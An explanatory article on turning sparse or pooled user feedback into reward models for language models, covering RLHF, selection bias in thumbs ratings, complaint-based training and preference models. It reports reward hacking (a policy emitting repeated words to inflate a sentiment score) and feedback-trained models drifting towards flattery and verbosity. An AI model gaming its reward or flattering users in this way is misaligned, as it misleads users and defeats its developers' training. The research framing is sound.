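# Learning Preferences over Language Model Outputs from Sparse or Aggregated User Feedback

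## What user feedback is and what it must be turned into

User feedback on a language model is any evidence its users give about the quality of its answers, such as a thumbs-down, a star rating, a vote between two drafts, a corrected sentence, or an annoyed reply. Companies use it to monitor a product and to train later versions of the model. To train on it, they must first turn it into a score that predicts how much people would like any text the model might write.

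A language model receives a text, the *prompt*, and extends it one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text it produces is a *completion*. A *preference signal* is a number derived from feedback on a completion, such as +1 for a thumbs-up or 4 for four stars. A *reward model* takes a prompt and a completion and returns a single score that predicts what people would prefer. The *policy* is the language model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts towards the ones that earned a reward.

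Much of the evidence comes from paid labellers rather than users. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, hired about 40 contractors to judge completions, many of which responded to prompts from customers. They concede that a labeller may misread what the customer wanted. Users at least know what they asked for, and Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), who examined 32 products that ask for feedback in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, add that users cost less than trained annotators and may represent the public better. Users' clicks do affect the models. Frik and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI reported that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and named among the causes a reward signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

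### From judgements to a trained model

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) built on several years of smaller experiments and trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) developed it further using summaries of Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues extended it to a wide range of instructions.

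*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the policy.

**Collecting judgements.** Developers draw several completions to the same prompt from the current model and ask a person to judge them. The basic judgement is the *pairwise vote*, a choice of the better of two completions. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine completions for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K completions contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise votes, so a ranking of four gives 6 and a ranking of nine gives 36.

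**Fitting the reward model.** Developers take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model until the completion that won a vote tends to score higher than the one that lost. They usually make the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. This makes the zero point arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged 0.

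The reward model is needed because the last step requires far more judgements than people can supply. In Ziegler and colleagues' tasks of continuing a story in a given style, the policy generated two million completions during training, and 5,000 human choices were enough for good results. That is one choice for every 400 completions, and the reward model scored the rest.

**Training the policy.** The policy writes a completion, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's internal weights so that high-scoring completions become more likely. Left alone, this process wanders off. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues use, the quantity to maximise is

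$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the completion, r the reward model's score, π(y|x) the probability the current policy gives the completion, ρ(y|x) the probability the starting model gave it, and β the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own completions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, hence the name "KL penalty".

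If β = 0.1 and a completion with a score of 2.0 has become 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(1,000), or about 0.69. That leaves a net reward of about 1.31, so the policy may drift that far for a score of 2.0.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried training with no penalty, using an automatic classifier of positive sentiment in place of the human judge. The policy produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", with a mean score of about +8.0, or 99.97% positive. This is an example of reward hacking, raising the learned score through features that do not make the text better. We can roughly estimate the penalty that such text would have received. If the starting model would have picked each of the 24 tokens in a continuation with a chance of 1 in 10,000, and the trained policy picks each almost surely, the logarithm of the ratio of their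 probabilities is 24 × 9.2, or about 221. With β = 0.1, the penalty would be about 22 points, which outweighs the score of 8.

How strongly the score affects the policy depends steeply on β. In the ideal result, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, training multiplies the starting probability of each completion by e^(r/β), where r is its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. (They write the weight of the penalty as 1/β, so a large β in their survey means a weak penalty.) Suppose a prompt has only two possible completions, equally likely at the start, with scores 0.2 apart. At β = 1, the better-scoring one ends up with a probability of 55%. At β = 0.1, it gets 88%. An error of 0.2 in the reward model therefore has little effect in the first case but decides most of the policy's output in the second. The penalty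 measures only distance from the starting model, so it doesn't discourage faults that model already had.

### What each form of feedback contains

Votes are the commonest raw material in research, but products collect much else.

| Form of feedback | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise vote | Which of two completions the user likes better | How much better, why, and whether either is any good |
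| Choice among several | That one completion beats each of the others on show | The order of the losers |
| Star rating | How satisfied the user is with one completion, on a private scale | Whether one user's 4 equals another user's 3 |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval of one completion | Degree, reason, and the view of everyone who clicked nothing |
| Edit | The words the user changed and the version the user settled for | The reason, and any fault that was not worth fixing |
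| Written complaint | What went wrong, in the user's words | A number |
| Behaviour (rephrasing, copying, sharing, leaving) | What the user did next | What the user meant by it |

A vote shows only that the winner is better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of the options may be wrong, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes comparisons as easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias, but with little information per label. A vote between two texts has only two possible outcomes, so it can carry at most one bit.

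The other forms of feedback don't arrive as the right kind of score either, and developers have some freedom in how they convert them. They can treat an edit as a pairwise vote in which the user's version beat the original. They can also use it to penalize the system according to how much the user had to change, as *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) does. If the penalty is the share of words changed and a user alters 12 words out of 80, the completion gets a preference signal of −0.15. A light edit therefore brings a penalty close to zero, even though it would count as a full loss in a pairwise vote.

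Complaints take more work to use because they are written in prose. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for YES or NO on whether water is wet, receives "YES, water is wet", and objects that she had asked for only yes or no. The method computes the probability of each token in the original answer twice, once from the prompt alone and once with the complaint added, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.02 with it, the logarithm of 0.02/0.6 would be −3.4, a strong signal against continuing after the first word, while the probability of "YES" itself would hardly change. A complaint can therefore locate the fault within the completion, which a thumbs-down or star rating cannot do. However, these probabilities depend on how the language model interprets the complaint,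 and a misinterpretation will push training in the wrong direction.

Behaviour is the most plentiful source of feedback and the hardest to interpret. Anything a user does in a product that may show approval is a *user signal*, whether or not the user meant it as feedback. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked with the logs of a large Chinese assistant. They note that a user who shares an answer may be pleased with it or about to complain about it. They looked instead for signs of dissatisfaction in the user's next message, such as a near-repeat of the same question or a message typed too soon for the user to have read a long reply. Even these signs are ambiguous, because people also repeat a question when they want a second draft of something they liked.

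### Why almost no text gets a second judgement

A film site has an easier job. A site with 10,000 films and a million members who each rate 20 of them would collect 20 million ratings, an average of 2,000 per film. If individual ratings scatter by about one star, 2,000 of them are enough to estimate a film's mean rating to within roughly 0.02 stars. The site can also compare the tastes of two members who have rated the same dozen films.

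Give an assistant the same 20 million ratings and they will fall on nearly 20 million different texts. The model that Ziegler and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Round that to 50,000 and count the possible texts of 100 tokens, a short paragraph:

$$50{,}000^{100} = 5^{100} \times 10^{400} \approx 10^{470}$$

Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even severe pruning leaves far too many to judge. With only two reasonable tokens at each position, a single prompt still has 2^100 possible completions, or about 10^30. Eight billion people each judging one completion per second would need about five trillion years to judge them all.

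Short answers are an exception, since a yes-or-no question has few sensible replies and the same one will come up repeatedly. Longer completions rarely repeat exactly, but near-copies are common. Halpern and colleagues observe that a model's outputs tend to follow a few ways of answering, with variations in phrasing, order and length. A reward model depends on these near-copies and has to treat a judgement on one text as evidence about similar texts.

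Users rarely react to completions, which reduces the data further. Hong and colleagues counted 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions. The typical completion in a product therefore has one judgement or none, which is called *sparse feedback*. Sparse feedback can still be enough to learn from. Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents and simulated robots to behave usefully with human feedback on less than 1% of the interactions. But a score for a text that nobody has judged is an extrapolation, and Halpern and colleagues list three kinds that are needed: from judged completions to new ones, from the prompts in the data to new prompts, and from the people who gave feedback to everyone else.

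### Too few judgements, and judgements from different people

Extrapolating from some people to everyone is difficult even with more data, because vote totals don't show whether people's preferences differ. Suppose ten users compare a short and a detailed completion, and six vote for the short one. The usual procedure records six wins and four losses for the short completion and fits one score to each text. Those totals are equally consistent with a population in which each person would pick the short answer six times in ten and one in which six people always want the short answer and four always want the detailed one. The short answer is a fair choice for everyone in the first population, but in the second it fails the same four people every time.

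*Pooled feedback* means judgements from many users merged into one total or score, without regard to who gave them. The 60% figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way with ten votes, and by half a point with 10,000. The extra votes solve the sparsity problem for this pair of texts, but they don't show which of the two populations produced them. Finding that out would require recording who cast each vote and asking the same people more than once.

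Sparsity and aggregation are problems that can occur separately. If one woman rates 30 of the thousands of answers her assistant gives her, her feedback is sparse but not pooled. When a million strangers vote on a single pair of texts, the pooled feedback is plentiful.

Judges often disagree. The InstructGPT labellers, who had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. When judging sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues' labellers picked the same text out of four 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Ziegler and colleagues themselves, who knew exactly what they were looking for, agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. Some of this disagreement is surely carelessness, and some arises because the texts are nearly identical. We cannot tell from agreement rates alone how much reflects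 real differences in taste. Standard reward modelling assumes, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noise around a common truth.

In a real product, the two difficulties usually occur together. For example, a log may contain one thumbs-down from one user on a text that no one else will see. From that click alone, we can't tell whether the answer was poor or the user had unusual tastes.

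## Choosing which feedback to collect

A company can put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every reply, occasionally ask users to choose between two drafts, read what users type next, or record their mouse movements. Each kind of feedback has its own errors, which carry over into any reward model trained on it.

### How often users respond

The usual claim is that 1–3% of users click thumbs up or thumbs down. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) takes this figure from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li et al., 2025), a paper on learning from dissatisfied users. *DRIFT* in turn cites a May 2024 blog post from Nebuly, a company that sells tools for analysing user feedback. Neither paper measured the rate itself. The announcement of a Nebuly talk, AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), puts the share at "less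 than 1%" of users. tianpan.co's *Why Your Thumbs-Down Data Is Lying to You* (2026) gives 1–3% as a share of interactions rather than of users.

The share of users who give feedback can be much higher than the share of replies that receive it. If 1,000 users receive 50 replies each and 2% of the users click a thumb once, only 20 of 50,000 replies, or 0.04%, get a thumb. Rates in real logs are also well below 1%. Hong and colleagues counted dislikes amounting to 0.16% of sessions, and Meta's users gave a Love reaction to about 0.1% of messages. A team that wants to train on clicks should measure its own rate per reply, and would be prudent to plan for one click per thousand replies.

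Users reveal much more in what they type. Wang and colleagues used WildFeedback, a set of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations, of which about 12% contain signs of dissatisfaction and 5% signs of satisfaction. They also cite other researchers' estimate that about 30% of conversations contain some kind of spontaneous feedback. These percentages depend on how a language model classifies the messages. In WildFeedback, GPT-4 assigned the labels using criteria it had derived from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down.

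| Feedback | How much arrives | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Perhaps one click per thousand replies | Strong opinions, and the point in the conversation at which people click |
| Ratings | As many as users stop to give | Each user's private scale |
| Pairwise votes | As many as the product asks for, less those that users skip | Length, formatting and opening words |
| Follow-up messages | Some feedback in roughly one conversation in six to one in three | More complaints than praise, and a model's reading of the words |
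| Mouse movements | Potentially every session on a computer | Scrolling, page layout and reading habits |

Edits and comments on parts of a text belong with long outputs, where a single verdict leaves out the most.

### Who clicks

Scarce feedback is a bigger problem when the users who click are not a random sample. Wang and colleagues describe them as having extreme opinions, strongly for or against. This is selection bias, because the users who give feedback differ from the others in the opinions that the feedback is supposed to measure.

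A hypothetical product sends 1,000 replies, of which 700 satisfy the user. Satisfied users click thumbs up 2% of the time and dissatisfied users click thumbs down 6% of the time, so the company receives 14 thumbs up and 18 thumbs down. The measured approval rate is 44%, although 70% of the replies satisfied the user.

In general, if a is the share of replies that satisfy, s the rate at which satisfied users click and d the rate for dissatisfied users, the approval among clicks is

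$$\frac{as}{as+(1-a)d}$$

The number of replies does not appear in the formula, so more data will not help. A million replies would yield 14,000 thumbs up and 18,000 thumbs down, so the ratings would still be 44% thumbs up.

If the company knew the two response rates, it could correct the distortion by dividing each count by its rate. Fourteen thumbs up at 2% represent 700 satisfied users, and 18 thumbs down at 6% represent 300 dissatisfied ones, so approval is 70%. The company could get the same result from just the ratio between the rates. Dissatisfied users here are three times as likely to click, so each thumb up should count three times, which gives 42 against 18, or 70%. If the company wrongly guessed a ratio of 2, it would estimate approval at 61%, and if it guessed 5, it would estimate 80%.

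The company can find the ratio of response rates by choosing some replies at random and asking the users who received them whether they were satisfied. Suppose it samples 400 replies, every user answers, and 70% are satisfied, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Satisfied users then outnumber dissatisfied users by 7 to 3, but there are only 14 thumbs up for every 18 thumbs down, so dissatisfied users must click (7/3) × (18/14) = 3 times as often as satisfied users. The company can apply that ratio to later clicks as long as the button, the users and their tasks stay much the same.

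Random prompts can also give a biased estimate, because users can ignore them. Suppose the 400 prompts reach 280 satisfied users and 120 dissatisfied ones, and 60% of the satisfied users answer but only 40% of the dissatisfied. This gives 168 favourable answers and 48 unfavourable ones, so the estimate is 78% instead of the true 70%. A short question that nearly everyone answers is therefore better than a long one sent to many more people. Chang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which frequent requests for feedback made users less satisfied.

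A reward model can still compare replies correctly when the dashboard is biased. In the example, the true odds of satisfaction are 7 to 3 and the odds among clicks are 7 to 9, so selection has divided the odds by three. If selection does this for every reply, the replies keep their order. On the logarithmic scale that most reward models use, every score falls by ln 3, or about 1.1, and the differences between scores stay the same.

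Approval rates can rank replies wrongly when the ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied users' click rates varies between tasks. Suppose people who want help with code are three times as likely to click when dissatisfied as when satisfied, while people doing a role-play click equally often either way. A coding reply that satisfies 70% of its readers will show 44% approval, and a role-play reply that satisfies 60% will show 60%. A reward model trained on these clicks would rank the role-play reply higher, even though it satisfies a smaller share of its readers.

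### When the thumb belongs to something else

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team, at Meta, trained classifiers to predict several user signals from the conversation and the latest reply: whether the user would continue within ten minutes, react with a love emoji, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment about the reply. In a small study, the predictions of continuing and of thumbs-up agreed well with a reward model the team had trained on annotators' votes. The team still judged user signals unsuitable as a direct training target because of four biases.

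The ratio of positive to negative labels differed greatly between types of use, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can therefore predict thumbs-up or thumbs-down quite well by recognising the type of conversation, without assessing the reply. Training a policy on this classifier's score could then reward it for steering chats towards the types of use that attract approval.

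Feedback also arrives late. Users often left a clarifying question unrated and then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. Suppose a man wants a present for his sister, the assistant asks about his budget, and he gives a thumbs-up to the list of suggestions. The log records approval only for the list, and the question that made the list useful counts as a reply nobody liked. Meta's thumbs classifiers came to score verbose answers above clarifying questions.

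Thumbs-up ratings are also concentrated at the end of conversations, where people and characters thank each other and say good night. A classifier trained on these ratings therefore scores pleasantries and flattery more favorably. Nie and colleagues link this to the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

Finally, the models gave too much weight to the sentiment of earlier turns and too little to the quality of the last reply. A user who has enjoyed the conversation so far may well approve of a mediocre reply.

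Nie and colleagues give no counts for any of these effects, so we can't tell which matters most. Their product is also built for entertainment, and people who use an assistant at work may click differently. But the mechanisms are plausible, and none is specific to Meta. The team had also seen its version 12 fail from over-optimisation. It relied mainly on annotators' votes and kept the predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up as extra scores for choosing among candidate replies.

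Votes avoid most of this because both completions answer the same message. The type of use, the user's mood and the distance from the end of the chat are the same for both, so none of them can explain why one won. The delay is harder to remove, because a user choosing between a clarifying question and an immediate answer can't yet see what the question would have led to.

### Votes against ratings

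An advantage of ratings is that a user needs to read only one completion, but users rate on different scales. Suppose completion A deserves 4 stars and completion B deserves 3. A strict user who takes a star off everything gives A 3 stars, and a generous user who adds half a star gives B 3.5, so the worse completion gets the higher rating. If either user had rated both completions, their habit would have shifted both ratings equally, and A would have been rated higher.

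With a long history for each user, a company could estimate how strictly each user rates and subtract that effect. Sparse feedback rarely allows this, because the company can't tell from two low ratings whether a user is strict or just received two bad replies.

Votes have a different weakness, which is that they become nearly random when the two texts are close in quality. If A is better by 0.2 stars and a reader's impression of each text varies by one star from moment to moment, the reader will choose A only about 56% of the time. Lambert shows a comparison from ChatGPT in which the two drafts had very similar content, and a vote on such a pair adds mostly noise. For this reason, some interfaces let the reader choose a tie. Others ask how strongly the reader prefers one text, on a scale of five or eight points, though in the early work with the eight-point scale the developers reduced the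 answers to a win or loss before training.

It is still an open question which method is more consistent. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on rankings and treat ratings as supplementary, but he offers no measured comparison. The agreement rate among the InstructGPT labellers doesn't show how well they would have agreed if they had rated the same texts one at a time. A proper test would have the same people judge the same texts by both methods, then repeat the judgments some weeks later. The argument for votes, that they cancel out each person's private scale, is good but theoretical.

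There is better evidence on how many votes to collect for each pair. Nie and colleagues took pairs of replies from user traffic and had three annotators vote on each. They then trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair with one of its three votes picked at random. They tested both on pairs with unanimous votes. The model trained on unanimous pairs chose the winner 70.9% of the time and the one trained on single votes 71.0%, against 66.8% for a baseline without this training. So single votes were good enough for training, at least when there were more of them. (The unanimous set was smaller, since it left out every disputed pair, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of noise.)

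Single votes were much less useful for testing. With single votes as the test labels, the model trained on single votes scored 60.2% and the untrained baseline scored 59.0%, so the test did not show most of the improvement. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore do well to collect one vote per pair for training and several votes per pair for a smaller test set. Nie and colleagues caution that their annotators judged how engaging replies were, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

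Factors that have little to do with quality can also influence votes. Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery and the first few words of the completion, which can sway a choice disproportionately. Inspired by the researcher John Schulman, he also asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers. Someone who has put an opinion into the prompt may reward the completion that agrees with it. Paid annotation can give the two roles to different people, but in a product the user who writes the prompt is always the one who votes.

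### Complaints in the next message

Users who reply "no, I meant the second edition" have given feedback without clicking a rating button. Such messages are common and often specific, so they seem to be the best data a product has for learning preferences.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports less encouraging results. It uses two large collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, to test whether the content of a complaint improves a model more than knowing only that the user was unhappy. The content helped on MTBench, a set of short, human-designed test questions, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. In part of this work, a large model rewrote answers either with the user's feedback or from scratch, and a reward model gave higher scores to the answers written from scratch.

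Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback works and the scoring is at fault. They first extracted complaints from open collections of real conversations. A language model then discarded those that expressed one person's wishes, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions that it should be vegan. The model kept 47.9% of the complaints. The rest might help an assistant serve the users who made them but would be misleading as general lessons.

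Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B each revised the criticised answer in 1,000 of the remaining cases, once with the complaint and once with only an instruction to improve the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the complaint and judged whether each revision had resolved it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% and 26%, respectively.

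In a controlled version, they also took strong answers to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had a model insert an error into each: a cause swapped with its effect, an essential detail left out, a wrong name, or a reversed condition. In one answer, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete every account. Because they knew what each error was, they could vary how much the feedback revealed about it.

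| What the feedback tells the model | Larger model fixes the error | Smaller model fixes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to put it right | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs-down carries about as much information as the feedback in the second row, which only states that there is an error. For both models, feedback that explained how to fix the error brought roughly three times the gain. This is a good reason to ask users for a few words about the problem after a thumbs-down. The gain from real users would probably be smaller, because the feedback in this experiment came from a model that had planted the error itself.

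Don-Yehiya and colleagues then tested whether an LLM judge, a language model asked which of two texts is better, would detect the improvement. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the user's question and the two revisions, without the complaint. On the real conversations, it tended to pick the revisions written without feedback. That could be reasonable where both revisions had fixed the problem, so they looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had succeeded and the other had failed. The judge picked the repaired answer in 34% of the 215 such cases for the larger model and 54% of the 274 for the smaller. It could also declare a tie, which counted as a failure, so it did not necessarily choose the unrepaired answer in all the other cases. It did better on the planted errors, with 54.6% for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller.

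Their explanation is that a model has trouble recognising a repair it could not have made alone. They tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge the smaller model's revisions. Gemini picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback. It also seemed to favour stylistic changes, while feedback led to more substantive ones.

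These results hold up fairly well for planted errors but less well for real conversations. The researchers checked a sample of the verdicts by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. If chance alone would give 60% agreement, a kappa of 0.24 corresponds to actual agreement of about 70%. Some of the "decisive" cases were therefore probably not decisive, and the 34% combines the judge's mistakes with mistakes in the list of cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the measure an approximation on real data.

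The comparison also favours feedback by design, since it grades a revision on whether it addressed a complaint that only one of the two models had seen. The judge's verdict cannot be checked against a human one because the annotators found the long answers too difficult to compare, so replacing the LLM judge with people may also be difficult. The experiment does show that an automatic judge's preference is weak evidence against feedback, and the negative result of Liu and colleagues relies on that kind of scoring.

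Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on the complaints, which neither the rewriting experiment nor the reply to it shows. They treated the reply that disappointed the user as the loser of a pair, had the current model write a new reply as the winner, and trained the model to make the new one more likely relative to the old. Nobody checked that the new reply was better. On WildBench, a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 48.7 to 51.7 points and one with 14 billion from 55.1 to 58.3. An alternative method, which used replies that had satisfied users as winners and the model's own replies as losers, lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9. The satisfying replies came from older versions of ChatGPT and may have been worse than what the new model wrote unaided, so this result doesn't show that praise is useless.

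The results were nearly as good when the model wrote its new reply without seeing the complaint. This suggests that the only information needed for training was which replies had disappointed users. But WildBench also relies on an LLM judge, and if that judge misses specific repairs, the content of complaints would look unimportant even if it mattered.

### Mouse and eye movements

Search engines learn from clicks, but a chatbot's reply gives the user little to click on, so Chang and colleagues looked for a substitute in how people read. They recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and, after quality checks, kept 1,336 questions from 59 of them. The workers chose unfamiliar topics and asked a chatbot at least three questions about each. They either compared two replies side by side or rated one at a time, while the page recorded their mouse position and used a webcam to estimate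 where they were looking.

On the 695 side-by-side comparisons, reward models that used only the text predicted the preferred reply about 55% of the time, little better than chance. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that also used the movements reached 64%. The most useful inputs were how long people spent on a reply and how far they read, and people tended to finish the replies they liked.

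The 64% is slightly inflated because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they then tested the model. The safer figure is the 61% accuracy they got without that selection, about five points above text alone.

Mouse data was more useful than gaze data. Removing the gaze data lowered accuracy from 64% to 63%, while removing the mouse data lowered it to 61%. People had to scroll through long replies, which kept the pointer close to the text they were reading. Gaze data mattered more for short replies. Mouse data is convenient for companies to collect because a web page can record mouse movements without access to a camera, but phones have no pointer to track.

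Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences and had GPT-4.1-mini score their replies out of ten. Predictions from text alone raised the scores by 0.12 points, and predictions from text and mouse data raised them by 0.35. Adding gaze data made the predictions more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19. Training on the workers' own votes, with a slightly different method, produced a gain of only 0.11. It is odd that predicted votes trained the models better than the actual votes, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

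Two features of the method limit its use in a product. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and record an opinion before continuing, whereas ordinary users skim, switch windows and leave the screen. The model also takes a reader's movements as input, so it can label only completions that somebody has already read. The workers had agreed to be recorded, but Chang and colleagues warn that their findings could encourage companies to track people without consent.

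## Turning votes, ratings and choices into scores

To turn votes, clicks and star ratings into scores, developers write a formula for how a text's score would affect the feedback it receives, then search for the scores that make the feedback they collected most likely. Each form of feedback needs its own formula.

### Pairwise votes

The Bradley–Terry model gives every text i a score s_i and sets the chance that it beats text j to

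$$P(i \succ j)=\sigma(s_i-s_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning, which is 50% when the scores are equal. The difference is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. If A beats B in 8 of 10 votes, the odds are 4 to 1 and A's score is ln 4, or 1.39, above B's. If B beats C in 7 of 10, the odds are 7 to 3 and the gap is 0.85. The gaps add up, so A is about 2.2 above C, and the model predicts that A will beat C about 90% of the time, even though nobody has compared them.

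People may then vote differently from the prediction. Suppose ten users compare A with C and only six choose A. No three scores match the vote shares in all three pairings. The best fit to the 30 votes is 0.71 for A, 0 for B and −0.28 for C, which gives A a 67% chance against B (80% in the votes) and a 73% chance against C (60% in the votes). These scores match none of the three vote shares, but they reproduce each text's total wins: 14 for A, 9 for B and 7 for C. The best fit always reproduces these totals when every text has its own free score, a result that Halpern and colleagues trace to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. This result matters a great deal when voters disagree for good reasons, which is a problem for voting theory.

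Developers find the scores by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For a vote in which completion y⁺ beat y⁻ on prompt x, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

In the example of A and B, a gap of 1.39 gives an average loss of 0.50 over the ten votes. A gap of 0 gives 0.69 and a gap of 3 gives 0.65, so the loss penalises gaps that are too small as well as gaps that are too large. Each vote pushes on the gap with a force equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the actual winner, so upsets move the scores far more than expected results do. At a gap of 1.39, each of A's eight wins widens the gap with a force of 0.2 and each of its two losses narrows it with a force of 0.8, so the total forces balance.

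A reward model replaces the list of separate scores with a network that reads the text, but the loss is the same. Each vote compares completions of the same prompt, so the loss doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. A score of 2 for a poem and 1 for a tax answer doesn't show that the poem is better. Nie and colleagues found that score differences between prompts often reflected length or the number of turns in the conversation instead of difficulty.

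Nie and colleagues also trained a model that reads both completions together and returns only the chance that one is better. After training on single votes, it picked the winner of unanimous pairs 72.5% of the time, against 71.0% for the model that scores completions separately. The gain is small, and the paired model can't score a single completion. They trained the policy on the separate scores and used both models to check the result.

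### Choices among several texts, and ties

When a user picks one text from a set S, the Plackett–Luce model gives text i the probability

$$P(i \text{ from } S)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{s_j}}$$

With two texts this is the Bradley–Terry model. The exponentials of the original scores for A, B and C are in the ratio 9.3 to 2.3 to 1, so a user who sees all three will pick A 74% of the time, B 18% and C 8%. The model treats a full ranking as a series of choices, first the best of three and then the better of the remaining two, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.74 × 0.70, or 52%.

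Many developers split rankings into pairwise votes. A ranking of nine texts then counts as 36 votes, although the labeller made only eight successive choices. This makes the fitted scores look more certain than they should.

The formula also assumes that the odds between two texts don't depend on what else is on the screen. Suppose users split evenly between a short answer and a detailed one, and the product adds a near-copy of the detailed answer. Plackett–Luce predicts that each will get a third of the choices. It seems more likely that the short answer would keep its half and the two detailed ones would share the rest. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with language models as judges and menus of three answers. When the choices were pooled over prompts, near-copies took votes mostly from each other, but the shift in log-odds was only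 0.10, enough to turn a 50% share into 52.5%. Within a single prompt, the shift was even smaller, and it was clear for only two of the four judges.

Many interfaces let users declare a tie. The simplest treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side. Another drops ties altogether. A third approach, Davidson's model, gives them a probability of their own. If d is the gap between the scores and ν the general tendency to call a tie, the chances of a win, a tie and a loss are in the ratio

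$$e^{d/2} : \nu : e^{-d/2}$$

With d = 1.39 and ν = 1, text A wins 57% of votes, ties 29% and loses 14%. Counting ties as half wins would give A a 71% share and shrink the gap to 0.92. Dropping ties would give A 80% of the remaining votes and keep the gap at 1.39, but would discard more than a quarter of the data. Scores from two systems may therefore not be comparable if the systems treat ties differently.

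Some sites also offer a "both bad" button, which supplies something that votes normally lack, a judgement of absolute quality. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, handle it by imagining a bad competitor whose score is fixed at 0. The chance of a "both bad" vote is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}$$

If answers A and B both score 0, a third of users will reject both, compared with only 6% if both score 2. We could not distinguish these cases from ordinary votes alone, because the gap between A and B is zero in each.

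### Star ratings

Since some people are strict and others generous, a developer has to separate the user's habit from the quality of the text. The basic model adds them up:

$$\text{rating}=\mu+b_u+q_y+\text{noise}$$

Here μ is the average rating in the product, b_u is user u's tendency to rate above or below that average, and q_y is the quality of completion y. If the product average is 3.8 and one user's ratings average 2.0, that user's apparent tendency is −1.8. But two low ratings are weak evidence, so the developer multiplies this figure by n/(n + m), where n is the number of ratings the user has given and a larger m shrinks the estimate more. If the variance of single ratings is five times the variance of users' tendencies, m is 5. After two ratings the estimated tendency is −0.5, and a 2-star rating from this user counts as about 2.5. After 50 ratings the estimate is −1.6, and the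 same rating counts as about 3.6.

This assumes she received answers of average quality. Users of an assistant almost never rate the same text, so the developer has to compare their ratings through something they share, such as the model version or the type of task.

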